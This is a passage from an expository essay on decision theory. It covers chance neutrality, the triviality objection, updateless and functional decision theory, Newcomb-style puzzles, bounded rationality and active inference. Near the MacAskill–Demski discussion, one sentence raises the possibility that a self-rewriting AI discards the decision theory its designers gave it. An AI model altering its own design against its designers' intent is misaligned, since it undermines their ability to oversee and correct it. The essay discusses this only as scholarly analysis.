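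### Chances as part of the outcome

An outcome's description can also include the chance it had of occurring. *How valuable are chances?* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2015) examines Chance Neutrality, the thesis that once an agent knows whether something is true, she should not care what chance it had of being true. Chance Neutrality and the principle that her beliefs should match the chances she knows together imply that a lottery is worth the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Stefánsson and Bradley deny that rationality requires valuing lotteries this way, so they reject Chance Neutrality.

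This allows for Allais's choices. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, MEU ranks a₁ above a₂ and a₃ above a₄ by the same margin, 0.09. In both pairs, the safer option lowers the chance of winning nothing by one percentage point. So the common choices are reasonable for someone who values reducing that chance from 1 per cent to zero at more than 0.09, and from 90 to 89 per cent at less than 0.09.

*What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) applies the same idea to unknown probabilities. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, which the agent thinks equally likely. She wins $10 if the coin she bets on lands heads. The fair coin gives her a one-half chance of winning, and the other gives her a chance of either 1 or 0. If a chance of 1 is worth 1 to her, a chance of one-half is worth 0.6, and no chance is worth 0, then the bet on the fair coin is worth 0.6 and the bet on the other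 is worth 0.5. She prefers the known chance for the same reason that people often prefer a sure sum to a gamble, which is that each additional amount, whether of money or of chance, is worth less than the one before.

Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, explains Ellsberg's preferences in this way. Suppose a chance p of $100 is worth √p, and the agent thinks the sixty unknown balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. Then f₁ scores 0.58 and f₂ scores 0.41, while f₃ scores 0.79 and f₄ scores 0.82. These are the scores the smooth model gave earlier, before we converted them back into utility.

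One agent can have both Allais's and Ellsberg's preferences. For example, she could value every lottery with known chances at the fourth root of its risk-weighted value, with r(p) = p². The root doesn't change how she ranks Allais's options. A chance p of a prize worth 1 is then worth √p, which gives Ellsberg's preferences.

But not every attitude to chances is acceptable. Bradley (2025) argues in *Chance as a guide to life* that if two acts have the same two possible outcomes, one should choose the act with the higher chance of the better outcome. Together with some weak conditions, this principle implies that one should respect stochastic dominance.

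### The triviality objection

If we can redescribe outcomes whenever someone seems to violate MEU, the rule may no longer exclude anything. The objection has four steps:

1. A prize may count as a different outcome whenever it comes from a different act or a different set of options.
2. These finer outcomes may have any utilities.
3. Whatever the agent chooses, some utilities make it the best option. For example, everything that the chosen act might yield could have a utility of 1, and everything else 0.
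4. A rule that no choice can violate gives no guidance.

Even someone who chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea maximizes expected utility if "tea instead of coffee" and "tea instead of cocoa" count as different outcomes. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that when Allais's choices are treated this way, "no longer is zero the same as zero".

John Broome's answer is to restrict the first step by counting two outcomes as different only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in regret seems to pass this test, because it is rational to want to avoid a painful feeling. So does a difference in politeness, as in Amartya Sen's example of someone who takes the medium slice of cake when there are three sizes, but the small slice when there are only the small and the medium. Her choices seem inconsistent, but taking the medium slice is impolite only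 when it is the largest. For the person with cyclic preferences about drinks, a difference in which drink she turned down fails the test unless there is some reason to care about it.

Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" is ambiguous here. If it only means that the agent's preferences are coherent, almost any distinction passes, including the one between the two cups of tea. If it means that her preferences are justified, decision theory needs an account of which preferences are justified before anyone can apply MEU. The stronger reading answers the triviality objection, but MEU then adds little to the argument about Allais. The common choices are fine if it is reasonable to care about risk itself, since risk can then be part of the outcome, and they are a mistake otherwise. Buchak and her opponents were already arguing about whether caring about risk itself is reasonable.

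James Dreier objects that a reason could make someone's choices rational without being the reason she made them. Bob declines gambles without expecting to feel any regret, so adding regret to his outcomes misdescribes him. The alternative is to distinguish outcomes only where the agent prefers one to the other, and Dreier suggests asking her whether she does. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that people facing Allais's choices could say whether they distinguish two kinds of zero payoff. Asking could also allow too many distinctions, since the tea drinker might sincerely say that she cares what the alternative was.

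### Preferences over impossible options

Finer outcomes also conflict with an assumption of the theorems that are supposed to supply their utilities. Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, which Broome calls the rectangular field assumption. If "Ann gets the kidney by a fair lottery" is an outcome, there must be an act that yields it in every state. But if Ann gets the kidney however the coin lands, the lottery isn't fair. Pettigrew's pairs have the same problem, since no act other than a₃ can yield "$5 million from a₃".

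An agent might still have opinions about such acts, but she could never reveal them by choosing. As Bradley and Stefánsson note, Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem because it doesn't make this assumption. It only requires preferences among propositions that could be true. But preferences then determine less than they do in Savage's theory. Unless desirability is unbounded in both directions, more than one probability function can fit them.

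### When a rule and a redescription agree

MEU can match any rule that gives each act a score, as long as each outcome's description includes the act that led to it. If every outcome of an act has a utility equal to the act's score, the act's expected utility also equals that score. An observer then can't tell from choices among those acts whether the agent follows the new rule or MEU with finer outcomes.

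More specific proposals make different predictions. If someone chooses a₄ over a₃ only to avoid regret, she should switch to a₃ after taking a pill that prevents regret, but Bob would not switch. An agent who values chances can prefer the bet on the fair coin to the bet on the coin with two identical sides, but Buchak's rule ranks the bets equally if she thinks heads is equally likely on both. *What is Risk Aversion?* also notes that a professional gambler may be indifferent to risk in the casino and very cautious about health. This is easy to explain if chances of money and chances of health have separate values, and harder if the gambler has a single risk function for everything.

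Even where the theories predict the same choices, they describe the agent's mind differently. *What is Risk Aversion?* treats caution as a kind of desire, because cautious people try to make the world fit it, for instance by hedging their bets. Buchak thinks that caution is neither a belief nor a desire, but a way of pursuing what one desires. Whether there is a fact about this depends on what utility is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts realists, who think that utility corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, with formalists, who think it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. A formalist has no reason to think that two theories with the same predictions describe different agents. A realist can think that one of them is wrong about what the agent wants, and can look for evidence beyond her choices, such as what she says she wants.

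## Choosing a policy instead of an act

Bradley and Stefánsson let the value of an outcome depend on what would have happened otherwise. In some decisions the payoff itself depends on this, because someone has predicted what the agent would do in another situation and acted on the prediction. MEU can then give two different answers, depending on whether the agent updates her probabilities on what she observes and then chooses the best act, or chooses the best policy in advance and follows it. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to everything she might observe.

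### When the two procedures agree

Let P(o) be the probability that the agent observes o, and let v(o, a) be the expected utility of act a once she has updated on o. A policy π assigns the act π(o) to o. In an ordinary decision, its expected utility in advance is

V(π) = Σ P(o)·v(o, π(o)).

Each term contains only one of the policy's acts, so she can maximize the sum by choosing the best act for each observation separately. An agent who updates and then maximizes does the same, so the two procedures agree for every observation with positive probability.

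*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red and is scored on its accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls (4/9 after one red ball is drawn, for example), which is the same probability she would get by updating.

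The formula assumes that the agent's payoff after observing o doesn't depend on what she would have done after observing something else, and that her policy doesn't affect how likely she is to observe o. It also relies on adding up the branches, which the maxmin and risk-weighted rules don't do, so those rules needed resolute choice or the infra-Bayesian update to keep an agent to her plan even in ordinary decisions.

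### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which the first assumption fails. Omega, an honest being who reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. You learn all this only after the coin has landed tails.

If you value each dollar equally, the policy of paying was worth

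½·(−100) + ½·10,000 = $4,950

before the toss, and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. But after tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. If you had known about the game in advance, you would have been glad to sign a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing, but nobody gave you the chance.

The second assumption fails in Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will rescue you only if he predicts that you will pay him $10,000 in town. Once you are in town, paying gains you nothing. But if you were someone who wouldn't pay, you would probably still be in the desert.

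*Counterfactual Mugging*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, where much of this debate takes place, distinguishes the two cases. The hitchhiker's willingness to pay benefits her in her actual situation. In counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to a version of the agent who saw heads, while the agent asked to pay knows the coin did not land heads. This makes paying much harder to defend.

Even when you choose a policy in advance, the best one depends on what else might happen. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise play Omega's game, paying is worth 4,950·(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000·p, so paying is better only if p is below about a third. Someone who replies that No-mega no longer matters once Omega has appeared has updated on seeing Omega, and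 needs to explain why she shouldn't also update on seeing tails.

### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also separate a plan from the choices that carry it out. In an example by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, a driver passes two intersections that look the same, and at the second she won't remember the first. Leaving the road at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Since she can't tell the intersections apart, her policy is just a probability p of continuing. Its value is

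4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose she has adopted this policy and reaches an intersection. She always gets to the first and gets to the second two times in three, so she might put the chance that this is the first at 3/5. If she reconsiders p on this basis, she maximizes

(3/5)·(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)·(4 − 3p),

and the best value is now 1/3. Driving with p = 1/3 is worth only 1 in advance. She has learned nothing except that she is at an intersection, as she knew she would be, and yet she wants to abandon the best plan.

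Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the second calculation is wrong, because she controls only the intersection she is at. Her probability of continuing at the other one should stay fixed at 2/3. If she is at the first intersection, continuing is worth (1/3)·4 + (2/3)·1 = 2, and if she is at the second, it is worth 1. Overall, continuing is worth (3/5)·2 + (2/5)·1 = 8/5, and leaving is worth (2/5)·4 = 8/5. She is indifferent, so she has no reason to depart from her plan. This seems right, and it means that imperfect memory alone doesn't force her to choose between planning and updating.

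### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem raises a different dispute that is often confused with this one. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each state by its probability given the act. Taking one box is worth 0.99·1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01·1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. The agent can't change what is in the box, so if q is her probability that it is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000·q and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Both theories maximize expected utility, but they use different probabilities.

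Neither CDT nor EDT gives the more attractive verdict in every case. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. CDT recommends smoking. EDT, on its standard reading, recommends abstaining because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, although some of its defenders deny that it does.

The agent in Newcomb's problem makes no relevant observation before she chooses, so she has nothing to update on. We need a case like the termite letter in Appel's *UDT1.01* (2024) to separate the two disputes. Your house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. A reliable predictor writes to you only if exactly one of these is true: you have termites, or you will respond to the letter by sending $100.

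Once the letter arrives, you should pay under EDT, because paying would show that you have no termites, but refuse under CDT, because paying can't remove them. Judged in advance, the policy of paying costs 0.99·$100 + 0.01·$10,000 = $199 on average, while the policy of refusing costs $100. In the table, you choose your policy before the predictor studies you.

| | CDT after updating | EDT after updating | Best policy in advance |
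|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

Choosing a policy doesn't settle the dispute about probabilities, though. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* considers agents who can commit after Omega has scanned them but before the coin lands. An EDT agent would commit to paying, because committing would be evidence of a favourable scan. A CDT agent would refuse, because the scan has already happened.

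### Updateless and functional decision theory

Dai proposed what later became updateless decision theory (UDT) by asking how an AI that knew its own program should decide what that program outputs. Any other process that runs the program, including a predictor's simulation, will get the same output from the same input. The AI should therefore consider all the consequences of each possible output and choose using its original probabilities, still counting the possibilities that its observations have ruled out.

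In this first version, the agent chooses only her response to what she has observed. Dai later found that this can leave her poorly coordinated with the choices she would make after other observations. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to her and offers her $10 or $20, but pays nothing unless she would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If she expects she would have chosen $10, she should choose $10 now. Appel compares this to a game among players with identical interests, who can get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another.

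The revised version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once. As McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states it, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E)·U(E)

for every mapping f from inputs to outputs, where E is a possible history and M(f, E) is its probability if she implements f. She finds the best mapping f*, and when she receives input X, she returns f*(X). Now she always says $20.

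This is still MEU, applied to policies, but the calculation is enormous. With two possible observations and two acts at each of ten steps, she might have to act at any of 1,023 points, so there are 2^1023 policies, or about 10^308. Appel points out that the prior must also describe how the environment responds to each policy. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, doubts that there is a fully satisfactory way to implement the idea.

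*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) shares Dai's aim but starts from something closer to CDT. In functional decision theory (FDT), a decision is the output of a mathematical function, and an agent considers what would happen if that function gave one output or another. If two prisoners who reason identically must each cooperate or defect, CDT recommends defecting, because neither can affect the other's choice. An FDT agent reasons that both will reach the same conclusion, so she compares the $1,000,000 each would get if both cooperated with the $1,000 each would get if both defected, and she cooperates.

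FDT also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem. The predictor has a model of the agent's reasoning, so the prediction would have been different if her reasoning had led to a different choice. The lesion doesn't depend on her reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by observing that, before the prediction is made, a CDT agent would happily bind herself to take one box, but she would see no point in binding herself not to smoke. Where events correlate with an act only because the act causes them, FDT gives the same advice as CDT and EDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later defended the theory in a philosophy journal.

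FDT does not yet have a complete definition, because nobody has a general account of what would follow if a function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that this supposition is mathematically false, and that everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million.

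### Is a good policy rational to carry out?

The main objection applies to UDT as well as FDT, and would remain even with a complete definition. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, presents it with two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take Left. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and you are the last person alive, so your choice can't influence anyone else.

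CDT and EDT recommend Right, and FDT recommends Left. MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation violates the basic requirement that someone who is certain what each option will yield should choose the one that yields the most. Schwarz makes the same point with blackmail. He argues that if you can escape ruin by paying $1, you should pay, even if people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed, because you no longer have the option of not being blackmailed.

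Abram Demski, a defender of UDT, replies to MacAskill that the description of the case supplies a prior. Someone whose policy is to take Left has a 10^−24 chance of burning to death, while someone whose policy is to take Right always loses $100. So Left is the better policy in advance unless burning to death is more than 10^26 times as bad as losing a dollar. Demski compares the objection to a gambler's complaint about an excellent bet that happened to lose. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the gambler can't take back his bet, whereas the person looking at the bomb can still take Right.

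MacAskill also asks why anyone should care about the prior. If you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches but have since learned that you prefer hummus, you should obviously order hummus. Demski replies that UDT also recommends hummus, because the best policy is to order whichever you turn out to like. Your preference in one case doesn't affect your lunch in another.

Supporters of FDT often argue that agents who follow it end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on which people are compared. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better, but among people in general, those who would refuse may do better because they face blackmail less often. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reader answers that one can invent such a world for any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares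 had already set such cases aside as unfair, since they reward or punish agents for how they decide instead of what they decide.

Schwarz has another example that is harder to dismiss in this way. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist. He values existing, even miserably, so under FDT he should have children. Men in his position who follow CDT don't have children and are happier.

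MacAskill proposes evaluating acts and dispositions separately. On his view, it may be best to become someone who cooperates with her twin, yet still be wrong to cooperate. Demski replies that CDT and EDT agents would often choose to follow FDT in future problems, while an FDT agent would have no reason to change. This matters when designing an AI that can rewrite itself, because the AI might discard the theory its designers gave it. But Demski's reply doesn't refute MacAskill, who accepts that a good disposition can lead to a wrong act.

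### Might the agent be the prediction?

An agent that judges each act by its effects may still be able to carry out the best policy. Suppose Omega predicts your answer by simulating you, and runs the simulation only when the coin lands heads. When you seem to see tails, you can't tell whether you are the real person after tails or the simulation after heads. If you give each possibility a probability of one half, and want the real person to have more money, paying is worth ½·10,000 − ½·100 = $4,950, the same as its value before the coin toss.

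In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine how far this idea extends. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right only 75 per cent of the time. They model the predictor as tossing a coin to decide whether to fill the box at random or to simulate the agent and fill it only if the simulated agent takes one box. An agent who weights each possibility by the number of copies of herself in it assigns a 1/3 chance to being the simulation, so CDT recommends taking one box.

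They prove that a generalization of this approach works whenever the predictions are a differentiable function of the agent's probabilities of acting. CDT then permits every policy that is best in advance, though it may permit worse ones too. If the predictions can jump, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs about where the agent is make the approach work.

The idea that the agent might be a simulation is much less natural when the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, which gives an agent little reason to suspect that she is a simulation. The approach also requires her to care about what happens to the real person. A commenter on MacAskill's post notes that someone who sees the bomb and cares only about herself should take Right, because if she is the simulation, her choice makes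 no difference to her. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests that we keep the recommendations but stop presenting them as a theory of rational choice. On this view, someone who pays Omega is cooperating with her past self. This makes it easier to understand why someone who had made a plan would pay. In Nesov's case, though, she had not heard of Omega until after the coin landed, so she never made a plan. She would have to keep a promise that her past self never made but would have made if asked.

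## Adding information to the objective: bounded rationality and active inference

An updateless agent may have more policies than she could ever compare. MEU ignores this limit because it assumes that calculation uses no time or resources. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe an antelope choosing which way to run from a predator. The predator would probably eat it before it had considered every path. They therefore add a penalty for deliberation to the agent's objective, measured in units of information. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, also puts information into the objective, but its agents seek information out.

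### Charging for deliberation

Suppose the agent has a default distribution p₀ over her options, which describes how she would choose without thinking. Deliberation changes it to some other distribution p. The size of the change is the divergence of p from p₀,

D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(x)·ln(p(x)/p₀(x)),

with the sum running over the options. Divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat. Going from an even chance of two options to certainty of one takes ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the same as one bit.

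The agent picks the distribution p that maximizes

Σ p(x)·U(x) − (1/β)·D(p‖p₀),

where U(x) is the utility of option x and β is larger the cheaper it is for her to deliberate. To find the best p, define

p*(x) = p₀(x)·e^(βU(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ p₀(x)·e^(βU(x)),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives U(x) = (1/β)·[ln(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + ln Z], and substituting this into the objective turns it into

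(1/β)·ln Z − (1/β)·D(p‖p*).

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second lowers the total unless p equals p*. So p* is the solution, and the decision is worth (1/β)·ln Z to her.

With two options of utility 1 and 0 and an even default, the better option gets a probability of e^β/(e^β + 1).

| β | Probability of the better option | Cost of deliberating | Expected utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
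| Near 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Towards infinity | 100% | 0 | 1 |

As β approaches zero, every e^(βU(x)) approaches 1 and the agent follows her default. As β grows, the odds of a better option over a worse one grow without bound, so in the limit she chooses the best option with certainty, as MEU requires. Her default must give that option some probability, because the formula can't raise a probability from zero. The rule is therefore a parametric generalization of MEU, but at any finite β the agent sometimes picks an option that MEU forbids.

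### What the charge measures

Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the resources an agent needs to narrow down its options. The amount depends only on probabilities, is greater for less probable results, and is the same whether the agent narrows the options in one step or several. Picking one option out of eight, for example, takes the same resources as halving the list three times. They compare this to compressing a gas at constant temperature, where reducing it to a fraction p of its volume takes work proportional to −ln p.

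The amount of information used is a poor measure of computing time. Suppose one person has to choose between a $1 note and a $10 note, and another between two chess moves, only one of which wins. If both start from a default that gives their two options equal probability and end up certain, both have used 0.69 nats of information, though the chess player had far more to work out. One could give each problem its own β, but that would require a rule for choosing it. Ortega and Braun leave the connection with computing time and memory to future work.

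A long-standing objection to optimizing under limited resources is that it makes the agent's problem harder, since she must now weigh the resources she uses as well as the utilities. Ortega and Braun answer that she doesn't have to solve this problem. She can draw options at random, keep the best so far and stop when her time runs out, and the formula will roughly describe the choices an observer sees her make. With two options, her chance of having found the better one is 75 per cent after two draws and 99.2 per cent after seven, close to the formula's figures for β = 1 and β = 5. I find this convincing, but it makes the theory more a description of a limited agent than advice to her.

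The default also matters a good deal. Suppose a traveller values the car and the train equally and takes each half the time. If a second, identical train starts running and her default gives all three options equal probability, she will take a train two thirds of the time. Critics of similar choice rules object that the odds between two options never depend on what else is available. Ortega and Braun reply that a new option may change the default or β. A default that gave the two trains a combined probability of one half would solve the problem, but the theory doesn't explain why she should have that default. The unit of utility matters too, since doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β.

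The same formula can apply to chance events, with the agent's beliefs as p₀. A gamble is then worth (1/β)·ln Σ p₀(x)·e^(βU(x)), which approaches its expected utility as β approaches zero. Negative values of β make the agent cautious. An even chance of 1 or 0 is worth 0.38 at β = −1, and as β falls towards minus infinity, only the worst outcome counts. A decision that involves both choice and chance therefore reduces to MEU only if β goes to infinity for the agent's choices and to zero for chance events.

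Negative values of β give a form of variational preferences, with a penalty proportional to divergence, and Ortega and Braun use them to explain Ellsberg's choices. Allais's choices are harder to explain. At a fixed negative β, the formula ranks gambles by the expected value of −e^(βU), so it satisfies independence, which the common pattern of choices in Allais's problem violates. Ortega and Braun suggest that β may change with the context.

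### Expected free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed active inference as part of a theory of how living things keep themselves in the conditions they need, and engineers now also use it to design artificial agents. An active inference agent represents her preferences as a target distribution P(s), which gives more probability to the states she likes better. A common choice is to make P(s) proportional to e^(U(s)), so that ln P(s) is her utility minus a constant. She then follows the plan π with the lowest expected free energy:

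G(π) = D(q(s|π)‖P(s)) + Σ q(s|π)·H(o|s).

Here q(s|π) is the probability she gives to state s if she follows the plan, and o stands for what she will observe.

The first term, risk, measures how far the states she expects are from the states she prefers. (This has little to do with risk in Buchak's sense.) The second term, ambiguity, is the average of H(o|s) over the states she expects, where H(o|s) = −Σ p(o|s)·ln p(o|s) is the entropy of her observations in state s. This entropy is zero if the state always looks the same, and ln 2 if it is equally likely to look either of two ways. She therefore has a reason to avoid states where she can't tell what she will see.

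Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, argue that MEU is a special case of minimizing expected free energy. Writing out the divergence gives

G(π) = −Σ q(s|π)·ln P(s) + [ambiguity − H(s|π)],

where H(s|π) is the entropy of the states she expects. If ln P(s) is her utility, the first term is her expected utility with the sign reversed. Their condition is that the bracket equals zero, which means that the ambiguity of each plan exactly matches the entropy of the states it might lead to. They describe this as removing both kinds of uncertainty. (The ranking of plans would also be the same if the bracket had some other value that was equal for all of them.)

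This special case is much narrower than it sounds. If both quantities are zero, the agent knows exactly which state each plan would bring about, so it has no uncertain outcomes to average over. MEU is meant to guide people who don't know what will happen.

Sajid and colleagues also give a condition under which expected free energy reduces to expected utility when the agent's preferences are over observations. In this case, she seeks both observations she prefers and information gain, which is the expected divergence of her later beliefs about the state of the world from her present ones. Removing the information gain leaves expected utility. Her observations can still be uncertain, but they must give her no information about the state. Removing the preferences instead leaves optimal Bayesian design, a method of choosing experiments for the information they yield.

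### The mouse in the maze

To compare the three objectives, Sajid and colleagues simulated a mouse in a T-shaped maze. There is cheese in one of the two upper arms, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The mouse starts in the centre, has two moves, and can't leave an upper arm once it has entered. Finding the cheese has a utility of 6, missing it −6, and everything else 0. The correct arm delivers the reward 98 per cent of the time. The experiment ran for 50 trials, and the cheese occasionally changed sides. The mouse couldn't learn from one trial to the next, so it began each trial thinking the two sides equally likely.

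| Objective | What the mouse did |
|---|---|
| Expected free energy | Went to the cue, then to the arm it indicated |
| Information gain | Went to the cue, then stayed there or returned to the centre |
| Expected utility | Went to the cue or waited in the centre with equal probability; after waiting, went left, right or down |

Sajid and colleagues explain that the mouse maximizing expected utility doesn't care about information, so it is indifferent between visiting the cue and waiting.

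Kuhn (2025) replies in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* that someone who maximizes expected utility would go to the cue. If the cheese is worth 1 and the wrong arm −1, guessing is worth ½·1 + ½·(−1) = 0, while checking the cue and following it is worth 1. With the utilities and reward rate from the simulation, following the cue is worth 0.98·6 − 0.02·6 = 5.76, and guessing is still worth 0.

The simulated mouse missed this because it chose among ten fixed sequences of moves, such as "cue, then left". Before the mouse has seen the cue, that sequence has an even chance of ending at the cheese, so it is worth 0. The list didn't include "go to the cue, then go where it points". The simulation therefore shows what an agent loses by ignoring what she will learn along the way. It is not an objection to MEU when the agent can compare whole policies.

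Kuhn also considers a version of the maze in which the mouse can leave the wrong arm. Over the two moves, a correct first guess now earns 2, a wrong one earns 0, and visiting the cue first earns 1. A mouse that values each unit of reward equally is indifferent between guessing and visiting the cue, but a mouse with any strictly concave utility function prefers the cue. If utility is the square root of reward, for example, guessing has an expected utility of ½·√2, or about 0.71, and visiting the cue has a utility of 1. Expected utility can therefore produce the caution that proponents of active inference have criticized it for lacking here.

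### The paraglider

In another of Kuhn's examples, the active inference agent is the one who fails to be cautious. A paraglider can try to climb either of two mountains separated by a chasm, and the higher one gives a better flight. A failed climb ends in the chasm, at a height of zero.

| | Safer mountain | Riskier mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1 km | 1.5 km |
| Chance of reaching the top | 0.6 | 0.4 |
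| Expected utility, if utility is height | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected utility, if utility is the square root of height | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| Expected utility, if utility is the square of height | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expected free energy with the sign reversed, up to a constant | 1.27 | 1.27 |

The last row uses height as the utility and adds the entropy of the result, which is 0.67 for both climbs. The active inference agent is therefore indifferent, whereas a utility maximizer can prefer either mountain, depending on her attitude to risk.

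The comparison is a little unfair because it gives only one agent a curved utility function. If the target distribution used the square root of height, the active inference agent would also choose the safer mountain, by 1.27 to 1.16. Kuhn recognizes that the theories can agree if active inference allows each agent her own utility function, but doubts that this fits the philosophy of active inference, which derives behaviour from physics.

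Active inference departs more seriously from MEU if we add a hill 0.7 km high that the paraglider is certain to reach. With height as utility, MEU recommends the hill, since 0.7 is more than 0.6. But a certain outcome has no entropy, so the hill scores only 0.7 against 1.27 for the mountains, and the active inference agent chooses the mountains despite a 40 per cent chance of falling into the chasm. If we multiply all the utilities by ten, the hill scores 7 and the mountains 6.67, so she chooses the hill. Her choice can also depend on how finely we describe the states. If the hilltop has two equally good landing spots and the wind decides between them, counting them separately adds 0.69 of entropy and raises the hill's original score to 1.39, so she chooses the hill again.

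Kuhn finds a closer match between active inference and a utility maximizer whose objective includes Ortega and Braun's information penalty. Suppose her default distribution is uniform over the states. By the earlier derivation, her objective is a constant minus (1/β)·D(q‖p*), where q is the distribution over states that an act would produce and p* is proportional to e^(βU). If p* is also the target distribution of an active inference agent, the divergence equals that agent's risk. A fully observed problem has no ambiguity, so the two agents rank all acts the same way. In a partly observed problem they differ slightly, because the bounded agent minimizes expected free energy minus ambiguity.

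Active inference therefore matches bounded rationality here, and it approaches ordinary MEU only as β grows. The match also applies Ortega and Braun's idea more broadly than they do. They penalize an agent for narrowing down her own choice, but the paraglider's distribution over states depends on loose rock as well as on deliberation, so rewarding her for an uncertain climb is hard to justify as a saving of mental effort.

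### Information for later use and information for its own sake

MEU already values information that might improve a later choice, which is why Good could prove that free evidence never makes a maximizer worse off in expectation. Active inference also values information for its own sake. Suppose an agent must guess which of two equally likely boxes holds a prize. She gains 1 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong, so guessing now is worth 0. A test that is right 75 per cent of the time would raise this to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so under MEU she should pay up to 0.5 for it. The test also has an expected information gain of 0.13 nats. An active inference agent who plans ahead adds this to the 0.5 and would pay up to 0.63. At a price of 0.6, she would buy the test and end up, on average, 0.1 worse off than if she had just guessed.

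Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, explains why adding information gain can nonetheless help. Wei compares active inference with the best policy in reinforcement learning, where an agent maximizes her expected total reward. When the agent can't observe the state directly, the best policy takes into account how each observation will change her beliefs and later acts. An agent using standard active inference instead plans as if she would learn nothing on the way, like the mouse with its ten fixed sequences. This undervalues observations, and adding information gain makes up for part of the loss.

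Wei proves an upper limit on how much reward such a planner loses compared with the best policy. Adding information gain lowers this limit by

(C + 1)·I / (1 − γ),

where I is the average information gain under the best policy, γ is the discount factor on future reward, and C limits how far the planner's behaviour can depart from that policy's. A lower limit on the loss doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, though. The proof also assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information, while the cue in the maze yields at most 0.69, so it doesn't cover the maze.

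More recent versions of active inference plan for future changes in belief. They already count how useful information is for later choices, so the added information gain can no longer correct for ignoring it. Wei notes that these agents may gather too much information unless their preferences are strong enough. Multiplying all rewards by λ reduces the relative weight of information gain to 1/λ, and as λ goes to infinity the agent maximizes expected reward.

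Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, consider problems in which an agent makes some observations before committing to an act. They prove that, for an agent who plans ahead, minimizing expected free energy is the same as maximizing reward plus information gain, with a weight of 1 on each nat. They present this as a way to avoid tuning the weight for each task. But the effect of a fixed weight depends on the unit of reward. If the prize, the penalty and the price of the test are all ten times larger, the test is worth 5.13 to the active inference agent and costs 6, so she no longer buys it.

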